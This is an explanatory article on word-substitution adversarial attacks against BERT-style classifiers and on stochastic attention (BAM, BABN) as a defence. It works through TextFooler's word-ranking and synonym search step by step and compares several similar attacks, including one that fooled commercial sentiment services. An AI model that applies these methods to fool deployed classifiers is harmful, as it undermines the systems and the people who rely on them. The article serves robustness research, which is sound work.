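# Stochastic attention as a defence against adversarial word substitutions in large language models

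## How word-substitution attacks work and how success is measured

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Their central operation, attention, updates the representation of each word in a text by taking a weighted average over all the words. Attention is ordinarily deterministic, meaning that the same text always produces the same weights. Stochastic attention instead draws the weights at random from a distribution that the model learns. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* that this change made a language model harder to fool with word-substitution attacks, which look for replacement words that keep a text's meaning for people but change the model's answer.

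Most models in this literature are classifiers. Researchers take a network such as BERT, which has already learned general English from a large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples to sort, for example, film reviews into positive and negative. For each text, the classifier returns a probability for every label, which is the model's confidence in that label.

These models are small by present standards. Zhang and colleagues described their result as being about "large language models", a phrase that papers from 2021 to 2024 used for networks with 12 to 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BERT-base, the usual target, has 110 million. Some models with publicly downloadable weights now have about 1 trillion, roughly 9,000 times as many as BERT-base.

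### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture, which multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of one token's query and another token's key is a score that determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's new representation.

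Stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and let $d_k$ be the length of a key vector. Attention then takes four steps:

$$\Phi = \frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad S = \exp(\Phi), \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} S_{ij'}}, \qquad O = WV$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores $\Phi$ from growing with the length of the vectors. The exponential turns every score into a positive number, the unnormalized weight $S$. Normalization divides each of these by the total for its row, so that the final weights $W$ for any one token add up to 1. The exponential and the normalization together are the softmax function, and the usual one-line version is $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. (Stochastic attention puts its randomness into $S$.)

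Suppose a text has two tokens with scores 1 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1, which sum to 3.72, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 4 and −2, the output is about 2.4. If the first word is then replaced by a synonym whose score is 0, both weights become 0.5 and the output falls to 1, even if the synonym has the same value as the original word. In a real model the value would change too. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel copies of this operation ("heads"). Each layer works on the output of the one below, so changing a single word can alter 144 sets of weights.

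### One attack, step by step

In one example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier labelled the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack program called TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", the same classifier labelled the review negative with 100% confidence.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an algorithm that shows how a program gets from one sentence to the other. The intermediate numbers and candidate words here are invented for illustration.

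The attack starts by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text to the classifier and records how far the confidence in the correct label drops. That drop is the word's importance score:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\backslash w_i})$$

Here $F_Y(X)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the full text $X$, and $X_{\backslash w_i}$ is the text without word $w_i$. If deleting $w_i$ changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the word's score.

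| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.99 | – |
| perfect | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| performance | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| actor | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| by | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.99 | 0.00 |

TextFooler discards "by" and "the" as stop words and starts with "perfect". It lists up to 50 of the words nearest to "perfect" in a set of word vectors that other researchers had tuned to place synonyms close together. The list might include "flawless", "ideal", "spotless", "exact" and "perfection".

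A part-of-speech check then removes "perfection" because it is a noun. Next, the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns whole sentences into vectors, compares each altered review with the original. "Exact performance by the actor" falls below the similarity threshold and is removed.

The attack submits the three remaining versions. With "flawless" the confidence in "positive" is still 0.97, with "ideal" it is 0.88, and with "spotless" the label flips, so the search ends. If several candidates had flipped the label, TextFooler would have kept the one whose sentence was most similar to the original. If none had, it would have kept "ideal", which lowered the confidence more than "flawless" did, and moved on to "performance". The search is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier choice. This example took nine queries: one for the original text, five for the deletions and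 three for the candidates.

A 20-word review with 50 candidates for each word has about $10^{34}$ possible versions, but Jin and colleagues needed only 166 queries on average to attack BERT on film reviews of that length.

### Five attacks and how they differ

Several other attacks follow the same plan. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a large hand-built database of English words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) use BERT itself to propose words. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) misspells words as well as replacing them, so it is not a pure word-substitution attack.

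| Attack | How it ranks words | Where the changes come from | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Drop in confidence when the word is missing | 50 nearest words in synonym-tuned vectors | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BAE | Same as TextFooler | BERT's predictions for a masked slot; can also insert words | Sentence similarity; part of speech for replacements |
| BERT-Attack | Drop when a mask takes the word's place | BERT's predictions with the word left in | Stop words, sentence similarity; antonyms in sentiment tasks |
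| PWWS | Drop when the word becomes "unknown", combined with the drop from its best synonym | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | No separate similarity check |
| TextBugger | Most important sentences first, then words as in TextFooler | Four character edits, or one of the 5 nearest words | Sentence similarity |

TextFooler's synonym lists don't account for context. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where "poor" might be replaced with "broke". Their attack, BAE, hides the word and has BERT fill the gap. This gives more natural English, but BERT can suggest a word with the opposite meaning, such as "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE relies on the sentence-similarity filter to catch such cases. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible, which pulls BERT's suggestions towards the original meaning and requires only one pass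 of BERT over the whole text. BERT still does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so Li and colleagues add an antonym dictionary for sentiment tasks.

TextBugger's four character edits insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or substitute a character that looks similar or sits nearby on the keyboard. They work because a misspelled word often falls outside the classifier's vocabulary. For each word, the attack tries all four edits, as well as replacing the whole word with another, and keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's confidence most.

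Every one of these attacks uses the classifier's confidence both to rank words and to choose between substitutes. Comparisons by Ren and colleagues help to separate the two effects. On long film reviews, a convolutional network started at 86.6% accuracy, and random synonyms reduced this to 45.4%. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word, but replacing words in reading order, reduced it to 10.0%. Using the full PWWS ordering reduced it to 5.5%, and cut the share of words replaced from 15.1% to 3.8%. Here the choice of substitute lowered accuracy much more than the ranking did, and the ranking mainly reduced the number of edits. On a ten-topic question dataset, the two contributed about equally to the loss of accuracy. A defence that only scrambles the ranking may therefore leave much of an attack's strength intact, though these networks were older and simpler than BERT.

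The filters are the weak point, because if a "successful" attack changes the meaning of the text, the model's changed prediction is not an error. Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed original texts with successful adversarial ones from three datasets and asked annotators to label the sentiment. The annotators gave the expected label for 90 to 96% of the originals, but for only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's texts and 84 to 85% of the texts from BAE's replace-only version. A version of BAE that also inserts words scored higher than the replace-only version on automatic sentence similarity, but annotators gave its texts the expected label less often. This is fairly direct evidence that the automatic filter measures the wrong thing. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) repeats an earlier finding that the encoder used in this filter is insensitive to antonyms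 and mismatched synonyms.

PWWS has no such filter, so some of its successful attacks change the meaning of the review. One published example turns a "funny" film into a "laughable" one. In another, the single substitution puts a 7 into the reviewer's mark of 1/10. Every success rate in this field includes some cases like these. They matter less when researchers compare two models under the same attack, but they make absolute figures understate the models' robustness.

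### TextAttack and its recipes

Most later experiments use TextAttack instead of the original programs. In this software toolkit, Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 attacks from interchangeable parts. Each attack consists of a goal function (which checks whether the label has changed), a set of constraints (the filters), a transformation (the source of substitutes) and a search method. A user can run a complete "recipe" such as TextFooler with a single command.

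TextAttack's recipes differ in places from the published attacks. Its default BAE replaces words but never inserts them, and it requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, whereas Garg and Ramakrishnan used 0.8. Its TextFooler uses a minimum word-vector similarity of 0.5 for synonyms, compared with 0.7 in the original paper. Its TextBugger keeps the four character edits and the word swap but ranks words without choosing sentences first.

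Reported success rates vary with the setup. Garg and Ramakrishnan reported a 48.3% success rate for BAE against BERT on short film reviews, while Morris and colleagues measured 61.5% using their recipe for BAE and their own trained copy of BERT. This 13-point gap is larger than many of the gains reported in papers on defences, so only comparisons within one experiment are very informative.

TextAttack also caches the model's output for every text it examines and reuses it if the search returns to that text. Caching does nothing but save time if the model is deterministic, but if the model's weights are random, the search can reuse one random output instead of sampling a new one each time.

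### What the attacker can see

All five attacks, as described above, are query attacks, meaning that they search by querying the target model itself. They also assume that the target returns its confidence along with its label, as many online services do. Li and colleagues used TextBugger to attack ten sentiment-analysis platforms and models this way, and fooled two of them, from Amazon and Microsoft, on every long film review they attacked.

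In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the model's predicted label. Deleting one word from a review usually leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker cannot compute the importance score defined above and needs a different kind of search.

At the other extreme, a white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a white-box synonym attack. TextBugger also has a white-box version, which ranks words by the gradient of the confidence (how fast the confidence changes as a word's vector changes), so it does not have to delete words one at a time.

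A transfer attack prepares the altered text on one model and submits it to another, the target. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, exclude such attacks because, they argue, these still require knowledge of the target's architecture to be effective. Earlier evidence does not quite support this. Ren and colleagues built adversarial reviews on a convolutional network and found that they also lowered the accuracy of a recurrent network, which has a quite different design. Li and colleagues found that texts TextBugger had altered using offline models were also effective against several commercial services. Both results predate BERT-style targets, so they do not show how well such texts work against a transformer.

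The distinction between query and transfer attacks matters for any randomized defence, because noise in the model's answers can misdirect a query attack's search at every step. A transfer attack searches on another model, so the noise has an effect only when the finished text is submitted to the defended one.

### Measures of success

Suppose a researcher tests a model on $N$ texts, the model classifies $C$ of them correctly, and the attack then flips $F$ of those $C$ answers. Four measures follow:

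- Clean accuracy is $C/N$.
- Attack success rate is $F/C$.
- Failed-attack rate is $1 - F/C$.
- Accuracy under attack is $(C-F)/N$, which equals clean accuracy times the failed-attack rate.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack therefore flipped 74.5 of every 86 correct answers, which is a success rate of 86.6% and a failed-attack rate of 13.4%.

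Success rate and accuracy under attack have different denominators, and they can rank two models in opposite orders. In this invented case Model B is the more robust by failed-attack rate, while Model A gets more texts right under attack:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Flipped by the attack | 630 | 360 |
| Correct after the attack | 270 | 240 |
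| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 70% | 60% |
| Failed-attack rate | 30% | 40% |
| Accuracy under attack | 27% | 24% |

This also happens with real models. Morris and colleagues trained one recurrent network normally and another on texts that TextFooler had altered, then attacked both with HotFlip, a white-box word-swapping attack. The normal network's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 64.6%, and the other's fell from 61.9% to 55.8%, which gives attack success rates of 16.5% and 9.9%. The second network is clearly better by success rate, although it gives more wrong answers with or without an attack.

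Papers on defences report different measures. Zhang and colleagues give the rate of failed attacks. *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives accuracy under attack for a defence that trains a model to depend less on a few important words. Converting between the two measures requires the model's accuracy on the same texts without an attack.

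The number of queries measures how much work an attack takes, and it rises with the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 166 queries per text on reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words. On the longer reviews, BERT-Attack needed only 454 and left the model with slightly lower accuracy, 11.4% compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. Query counts matter most where a service charges for queries or limits them, as Li and colleagues point out about commercial platforms. If a defence doubles the number of queries without lowering the success rate, an attacker with free, unlimited access to the model will still succeed as often as before.

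## How attention weights are drawn from a learned distribution

Stochastic attention was used in image captioning before it was used to defend against attacks. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) extended methods from object recognition and machine translation to build a network that captions a picture word by word, weighting the picture's parts differently for each word. They trained two versions, the first with "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average of all the parts, as transformers later did with words. The second used "hard" attention, which treats the same weights as probabilities and samples a single part.

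### Why random attention was hard to train

Training relies on gradients, which measure how much a network's error changes when each parameter changes slightly. This calculation does not work for hard attention. Suppose the network picks the first of two parts of the input with probability 0.73. If a small change in a parameter raises this to 0.74, the pick almost always stays the same, so the output does not change and the gradient does not show which choice is better.

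Xu and colleagues got around this with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method from reinforcement learning. The training program samples a choice $z$ and checks how much probability, $f(x,z)$, the network then gives to the correct answer. If the result beats a baseline $B$, the program makes that choice more likely, and otherwise less likely. In the notation of Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, the gradient estimate from one sample is

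$$\nabla_\theta \log f(x,z) + \big(\log f(x,z) - B\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

where $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of the choice. The estimate is right on average but has high variance: two samples for the same picture can push the parameters in opposite directions. To reduce the noise, Xu and colleagues used a running average of past results as the baseline, rewarded the network for keeping its probabilities spread out, and on about half the images replaced the random pick with the ordinary weighted average. Lawson, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference*, also describe REINFORCE as noisy and slow, and did better with other gradient estimators on a speech task.

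Hard attention slightly outscored soft attention in the original captioning work, by 25.0 to 24.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. In *Bayesian Attention Modules*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on a newer network, and soft attention outscored hard attention by 32.2 to 26.5.

Deng and colleagues tested whether hard attention did worse because of its random choices or only because of how it was trained. On German-to-English translation, they removed the sampling noise by computing the exact average over every word that hard attention could pick. A model trained on the exact probability of the correct translation scored 33.29 BLEU, compared with 32.77 for soft attention. Standard hard attention, which optimizes a looser substitute for that probability, scored 31.00, and only 31.40 with the sampling noise removed. So the random choices did no harm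 in themselves, and in this experiment the substitute objective lowered the score more than the sampling noise did.

Picking one word at a time is also a poor fit for transformers, which mix information from many words. Deng and colleagues got their worst result, 30.05 BLEU, when they used a Dirichlet distribution instead. It seems like the natural alternative because each draw from it is a full set of attention weights, a list of positive numbers that add up to 1.

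The reason for this is less clear than later papers suggest. Fan and colleagues blame the Dirichlet's lack of a simple reparameterization, a fixed formula that computes a random draw from the learned parameters and a separate random number. For example, a draw from a normal distribution is $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, $z$ changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so ordinary gradients work. The Dirichlet has no formula this simple, but *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih, 2018) showed how to get accurate gradients for it by differentiating its cumulative distribution function without inverting it. Deng and colleagues had used a method of this kind. Their own explanation is that training left the Dirichlet weights too uniform. They also tried two distributions that do have simple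 reparameterizations, and neither fixed the problem, which suggests that noisy gradients were not the only cause.

### Sampling first and normalizing afterwards

Fan and colleagues' Bayesian Attention Modules (BAM) avoid the Dirichlet. BAM draws each unnormalized weight $S$ separately from a distribution over positive numbers, then normalizes the weights as ordinary attention does.

The main version uses the Weibull distribution, which has a shape $k$ and a scale $\lambda$. Its reparameterization is

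$$S = \lambda\,\big(-\log(1-\epsilon)\big)^{1/k}, \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The scale $\lambda$ of the Weibull distribution sets the size of a typical draw, and a larger shape $k$ makes the draws cluster more tightly. BAM sets $\lambda = \exp(\Phi)/\Gamma(1+1/k)$, where $\Phi$ is the usual attention score and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The distribution's mean is $\lambda\,\Gamma(1+1/k)$, so the average draw equals $\exp(\Phi)$, the unnormalized weight in ordinary attention. BAM is therefore ordinary attention with each unnormalized weight multiplied by random noise that averages 1. The noise disappears as $k$ grows towards infinity.

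A second version uses the lognormal distribution, $S = \exp(\Phi + \sigma\epsilon - \sigma^2/2)$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The constant $-\sigma^2/2$ cancels when the weights are normalized, so this version is equivalent to adding normally distributed noise to the scores before the softmax. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) uses the same construction, with a learnable noise level, to estimate the uncertainty of electricity-demand forecasts. In a test by Fan and colleagues on questions about images with added noise, the Weibull version answered 62.9% correctly, the lognormal version 61.6% and ordinary attention 61.3%.

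The researcher sets BAM's shape $k$ by hand, as a single number for each dataset. The table gives five of the values that Fan and colleagues list for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, for the datasets on which Zhang and colleagues later ran their attacks. The last column is the standard deviation of $S$ as a percentage of its mean, calculated from $k$.

| Dataset | Task | $k$ | Spread of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
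| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 100 | 1.3% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 10 | 12% |

On SST-2, QQP and RTE, these models are nearly deterministic. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores 1 and 0, ordinary attention gives the first token a weight of 0.731. With $k = 1{,}000$, a low draw for the first token ($\epsilon = 0.1$) and a high one for the second ($\epsilon = 0.9$) would lower that weight only to 0.730.

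### How BABN learns the spread

Bayesian Attention Belief Networks (BABN; Zhang et al., 2021) still draw from a Weibull distribution but compute its shape $k$ from the text, separately for every pair of tokens. Some weights can then be almost fixed while others vary widely.

It starts with a prior, which is the distribution a model assumes before it takes the evidence into account. BABN's prior for each unnormalized weight is a gamma distribution. This covers the positive numbers and can put most of its probability near zero while still allowing large values. It has a shape $\alpha$, which raises the typical value, and a rate $\beta$, which lowers it. The rate is a constant. A small two-layer network followed by a softmax computes $\alpha$ from the keys:

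$$\alpha^l = \text{softmax}\big(f_2^l(\text{ReLU}(f_1^l(K^l)))\big)$$

Here $l$ is the index of the attention layer, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are linear layers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula uses only the keys, so the prior describes how much weight a token should get regardless of which token is attending to it. Gamma draws with the same rate form a Dirichlet draw once normalized, so BABN's prior on the final weights is a Dirichlet, but training never has to sample from it.

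The second part is the posterior, the distribution of the weights given both the text and the correct answer. Computing it exactly would require summing the probability of the answer over all possible weights in all layers, which is not feasible. BABN instead uses variational inference, which trains a distribution from a simpler family to match the posterior as closely as possible.

BABN uses the Weibull family, following *WHAI* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a method for finding the topics of documents. The Weibull has a similar shape to the gamma but is easier to sample with usable gradients, and there is an exact formula for the difference between the two. *WHAI* reports that a Weibull matches a gamma closely unless $\alpha$ is near zero or very large. The match may be worse in BABN, because the values of $\alpha$ average only 0.02 in a 50-token text if the softmax runs over tokens,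 as it does in BAM. The practical advantages of the Weibull hold either way.

BABN's approximate posterior also depends on the text alone, because the correct answer is unavailable once the model is in use. Zhang and colleagues argue that the text carries enough information about the answer for this to work.

### The upward and downward paths

The third part is the network that produces $k$ and $\lambda$. It combines two streams of information:

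$$k^l = \rho\,\ln\!\big[1+\exp(f_1^l(h^l))\big] + \exp(\Phi^l)$$

$$\lambda^l = \sigma\,\ln\!\big[1+\exp(f_2^l(h^l))\big] + \frac{\exp(\Phi^l)}{\Gamma(1+1/k^l)}$$

The linear layers $f_1$ and $f_2$ here are separate from those of the prior. The function $\ln[1+\exp(\cdot)]$ turns any number into a positive one, and $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are constants that the researcher sets.

The scores $\Phi^l$ carry the random, "downward" stream. The weights that BABN samples in the first attention layer affect that layer's output, which determines the second layer's keys and queries. These determine the distribution from which BABN samples the second layer's weights, and the same process continues to the last layer. BAM has this dependence between layers too.

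What BABN adds is the hidden state $h^l$, the deterministic "upward" stream. It starts from the first layer's attention weights before any sampling, and passes through one more linear layer for each attention layer, in reverse order:

$$h^{L+1} = \text{softmax}(\Phi^1), \qquad h^l = \ln\!\big[1+\exp(f_3^l(h^{l+1}))\big]$$

where $L$ is the number of attention layers. The names make sense if one pictures the first layer at the top. Every layer thus gets some information about the text that the random draws have not disturbed.

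Zhang and colleagues tested both additions on questions about images. Setting $\rho = 0$, so that $h$ no longer affects the shape, cut accuracy from 66.9% to 44.6%. A likely reason is that $k$ then equals $\exp(\Phi)$, which is very small for tokens with low scores. A score of −2 gives $k = 0.14$, and half the draws from that Weibull distribution are less than a hundred-thousandth of its mean. The $\rho$ term keeps $k$ away from zero. Zhang and colleagues used $\rho = 1.5$ in this test and found that any value from 1 to 4 works about equally well.

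Setting $\sigma = 0$ lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is unsurprising because $\sigma$ was 0.000001 in every experiment in the paper. In effect, BABN learns the spread of each weight and leaves its mean at $\exp(\Phi)$.

### The training objective

The fourth part is the quantity that training maximizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(S)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, S)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(S)\,\|\,p(S)\big)$$

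Here $x$ is the text, $y$ the correct answer, $p(S)$ the gamma prior and $q(S)$ the Weibull approximation. The first term, the likelihood, is the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over random draws of the weights. It is high when the model is right under many different draws.

The second term is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. For one Weibull and one gamma distribution it is

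$$\frac{\gamma\alpha}{k} - \alpha\log\lambda + \log k + \beta\lambda\,\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{k}\right) - \gamma - 1 - \alpha\log\beta + \log\Gamma(\alpha)$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The $\log k$ term matters for a defence that depends on randomness. A model could improve its likelihood by making $k$ enormous, which would remove the noise, but the penalty grows without limit as $k$ does. It grows slowly, though, so the formula alone does not guarantee much randomness in a trained model.

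The whole objective, called the evidence lower bound, cannot exceed the log-probability of the correct answer under the full random model. Maximizing it therefore raises that probability and brings the Weibull distributions closer to the true posterior.

Each training step needs only one set of random numbers. Given the draws in the earlier layers, the exact formula gives the penalty for the next layer, which reduces the noise in the gradients. Using the formula seems to be essential, because when Fan and colleagues estimated BAM's penalty entirely by sampling, training became very unstable and often produced invalid numbers. Zhang and colleagues also start with a small weight on the penalty and raise it to 1 during training.

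### One draw with numbers

Take the two tokens with scores 1 and 0 again, and set $\rho = \sigma = 0$ to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the random numbers are 0.1 for the first token and 0.9 for the second.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Score $\Phi$ | 1 | 0 |
| Shape $k = \exp(\Phi)$ | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Scale $\lambda = \exp(\Phi)/\Gamma(1+1/k)$ | 3.06 | 1.00 |
| Random number $\epsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
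| $-\log(1-\epsilon)$ | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Sampled $S$ | 1.34 | 2.30 |
| Sampled weight | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary weight | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The first token's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.37. With the tokens' values still 4 and −2, the output falls from 2.4 to 0.2. In the earlier example, replacing the first word with a lower-scoring synonym reduced the output only to 1, so one draw can disturb this layer more than a word substitution does. If the two random numbers were swapped, the weight would be 0.98 and the output 3.9.

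The realistic setting of $\rho = 1.5$ reduces the noise. If the linear layer $f_1$ returns 0 for both tokens, the shapes become 3.76 and 2.04, and the draws in the table give a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.37.

The KL penalty depends on the prior. For example, using the same invented prior for both tokens, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, gives a penalty of 2.26 for the first token and 0.28 for the second. The first penalty is larger because that token's average weight of 2.72 is further from the prior's average of 0.5.

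The random numbers 0.1 and 0.9 are also the most extreme that BABN allows. In theory $\epsilon$ can be anything between 0 and 1, but Zhang and colleagues restricted it to this range because they ran into numerical problems. The first token's weight in this example therefore stays between 0.37 and 0.98. The restriction also lowers the average of the second token's draws from 1 to 0.83, so a model trains on slightly different weights, on average, from those the theory describes.

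### Converting a pretrained model

BABN computes its distributions from the keys and queries that a transformer already has, so researchers do not need to train a model from scratch. Zhang and colleagues start from a pretrained model, keep all its parameters, add the small linear layers described above, and turn on sampling when they fine-tune it on a particular task. The original training on general text remains deterministic.

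They measured the cost on ALBERT-base, which has 12 attention layers but far fewer parameters than BERT-base because its layers share them:

| Attention | Parameters | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7 million | 0.26 |
| BAM | 11.7 million | 0.35 |
| BABN | 12.4 million | 0.41 |

Zhang and colleagues describe BABN as "only slightly increasing the memory and computational cost". That is fair for the number of parameters, which rises by 6% on ALBERT, but each step takes 58% longer. ALBERT is small, so the relative increase in parameters is probably larger than it would be in other models. On a translation model with 42 million parameters, the count did not visibly change, and the time per step rose from 0.08 to 0.11 seconds.

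That translation model is the one Deng and colleagues had used, which allows a direct comparison with the earlier kinds of random attention:

| Attention | What the model samples | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Soft (ordinary) | Nothing | 32.77 |
| Hard | One word | 31.00 |
| Dirichlet | A full set of weights | 30.05 |
| Variational | One word, guided in training by a network that sees the answer | 33.30 |
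| BAM | Unnormalized weights, fixed $k$ | 33.81 |
| BABN | Unnormalized weights, learned $k$ | 34.23 |

BAM and BABN are the only methods here that sample weights over many words at once and beat ordinary attention. Neither needs the extra network that raises the variational model to 64 million parameters.

### Sampled weights and mean weights

A trained BAM or BABN model can run with either sampled or mean attention weights. With sampled weights, the model draws new random numbers on every run, so its confidence, and sometimes its label, can change between runs on the same text. With mean weights, the model is deterministic because it replaces each unnormalized weight with its expected value and then normalizes as usual.

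Both Fan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with mean weights and uncertainty with sampled weights. Answers that vary a lot between runs indicate high uncertainty. For questions about images, Zhang and colleagues took 20 draws.

The choice between mean and sampled weights matters a great deal for attacks. BAM's expected unnormalized weight is exactly $\exp(\Phi)$, and BABN's is almost the same because $\sigma$ is so small. With mean weights, either model is therefore in practice an ordinary transformer fine-tuned in an unusual way. It returns the same confidence every time for the same text, so an attacker's importance scores contain no noise. Any extra robustness has to come from the parameters, which training may have made less sensitive to changes in attention. With sampled weights, robustness could also come from the noise in the model's outputs.

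Averaging the outputs of many sampled runs is not equivalent to one run with mean weights, because normalization and the later layers are nonlinear. The gap can be large: Deng and colleagues found that models trained by sampling a single word to attend to performed badly when tested with averaged weights. BAM and BABN seem to work with averaged weights, perhaps because each draw already spreads weight over many words.

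### Other ways to sample attention

*Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* (Pei, Wang and Szarvas, 2021) uses a different source of randomness, the Gumbel-softmax. The Gumbel-softmax adds noise $g = -\log(-\log u)$ to each score, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then divides by a temperature $\tau$ and applies the softmax. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token, which resembles hard attention but still has usable gradients, while a high temperature spreads the weight out. At $\tau = 1$, scores of 1 and 0 with $u = 0.1$ and $0.9$ give the first token a weight of 0.11, a bigger change than in the BABN example.

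This much noise reduced a small one-layer transformer's accuracy at classifying long film reviews from 87.0% with ordinary attention to 82.6% with Gumbel-softmax attention at $\tau = 1$. Raising $\tau$ to 40 restored the accuracy on film reviews but lost an improvement on product reviews, which the model had not trained on. Pei and colleagues therefore added a second random step before the first. The model compares each key with a small set of learned vectors, called centroids, and replaces the key with a random mixture of them. This "hierarchical" version reached 87.6% on film reviews and 67.1% on product reviews, compared with 65.0% on product reviews for ordinary attention.

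Pei and colleagues ran their models ten times on each text and used the variation between runs to measure uncertainty. They did not attack the models, and nobody appears to have tested the method against word substitutions since. Their models were small and trained from scratch, so even the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a pretrained model such as BERT.

Newer work on sampled attention still focuses on uncertainty. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) adds randomness only when a trained model runs, without changing its parameters. The method treats the ordinary attention weights as probabilities, draws $\nu$ tokens and averages their values. With $\nu = 1$ this is hard attention, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches ordinary attention. For weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and $\nu =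 10$, the first token's sampled weight has a standard deviation of 0.14. Yadav and colleagues choose $\nu$ so that the variation between runs matches the model's typical error on held-out data. They tested the method on weather forecasts, time series and regression tasks, but not on attacks. A defence built this way would take little work to add to an existing model, but it would lack the training under noise that BAM and BABN provide, so its protection would have to come entirely from randomness at the time of the attack.

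## The 2021 test on ALBERT

Most of the evidence that stochastic attention helps against word-substitution attacks comes from one experiment in the BABN paper. Zhang and colleagues expected random connections between layers to make it harder to find changes that fool a model. They attacked three versions of ALBERT-base, found that more attacks failed against BABN than against deterministic attention, and concluded that BABN was more robust "due to the stochastic connections".

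They also wrote that, to their knowledge, this was "the first time to show that stochastic attention could improve adversarial robustness" in large language models. That seems right, although ALBERT-base was small even in 2021. In the nearest earlier test, of BAM, Fan and colleagues added random noise to image features, which is much easier to withstand than a search for the most damaging change.

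### Tasks and attacks

Zhang and colleagues used five datasets from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English tests for language models. The last column of this table gives the number of labelled texts in each dataset's validation set, which is kept out of training and used for evaluation. These counts come from Hugging Face's *GLUE* page.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Validation texts |
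|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing | 408 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence from the linguistics literature is grammatical | 1,043 |
| RTE | Whether one passage of news or Wikipedia text implies another | 277 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent | 40,430 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 872 |

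Only SST-2 is a sentiment task like the examples in earlier sections. In RTE, for instance, the model has to classify "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" as not implying "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq".

For each dataset, the researchers started from the same pretrained ALBERT-base and fine-tuned it with deterministic attention, BAM or BABN. Stochastic attention did not cost any accuracy on unaltered texts, apart from 0.1 points for BAM on QQP. These are averages over five training runs:

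| Attention | MRPC | CoLA | RTE | QQP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
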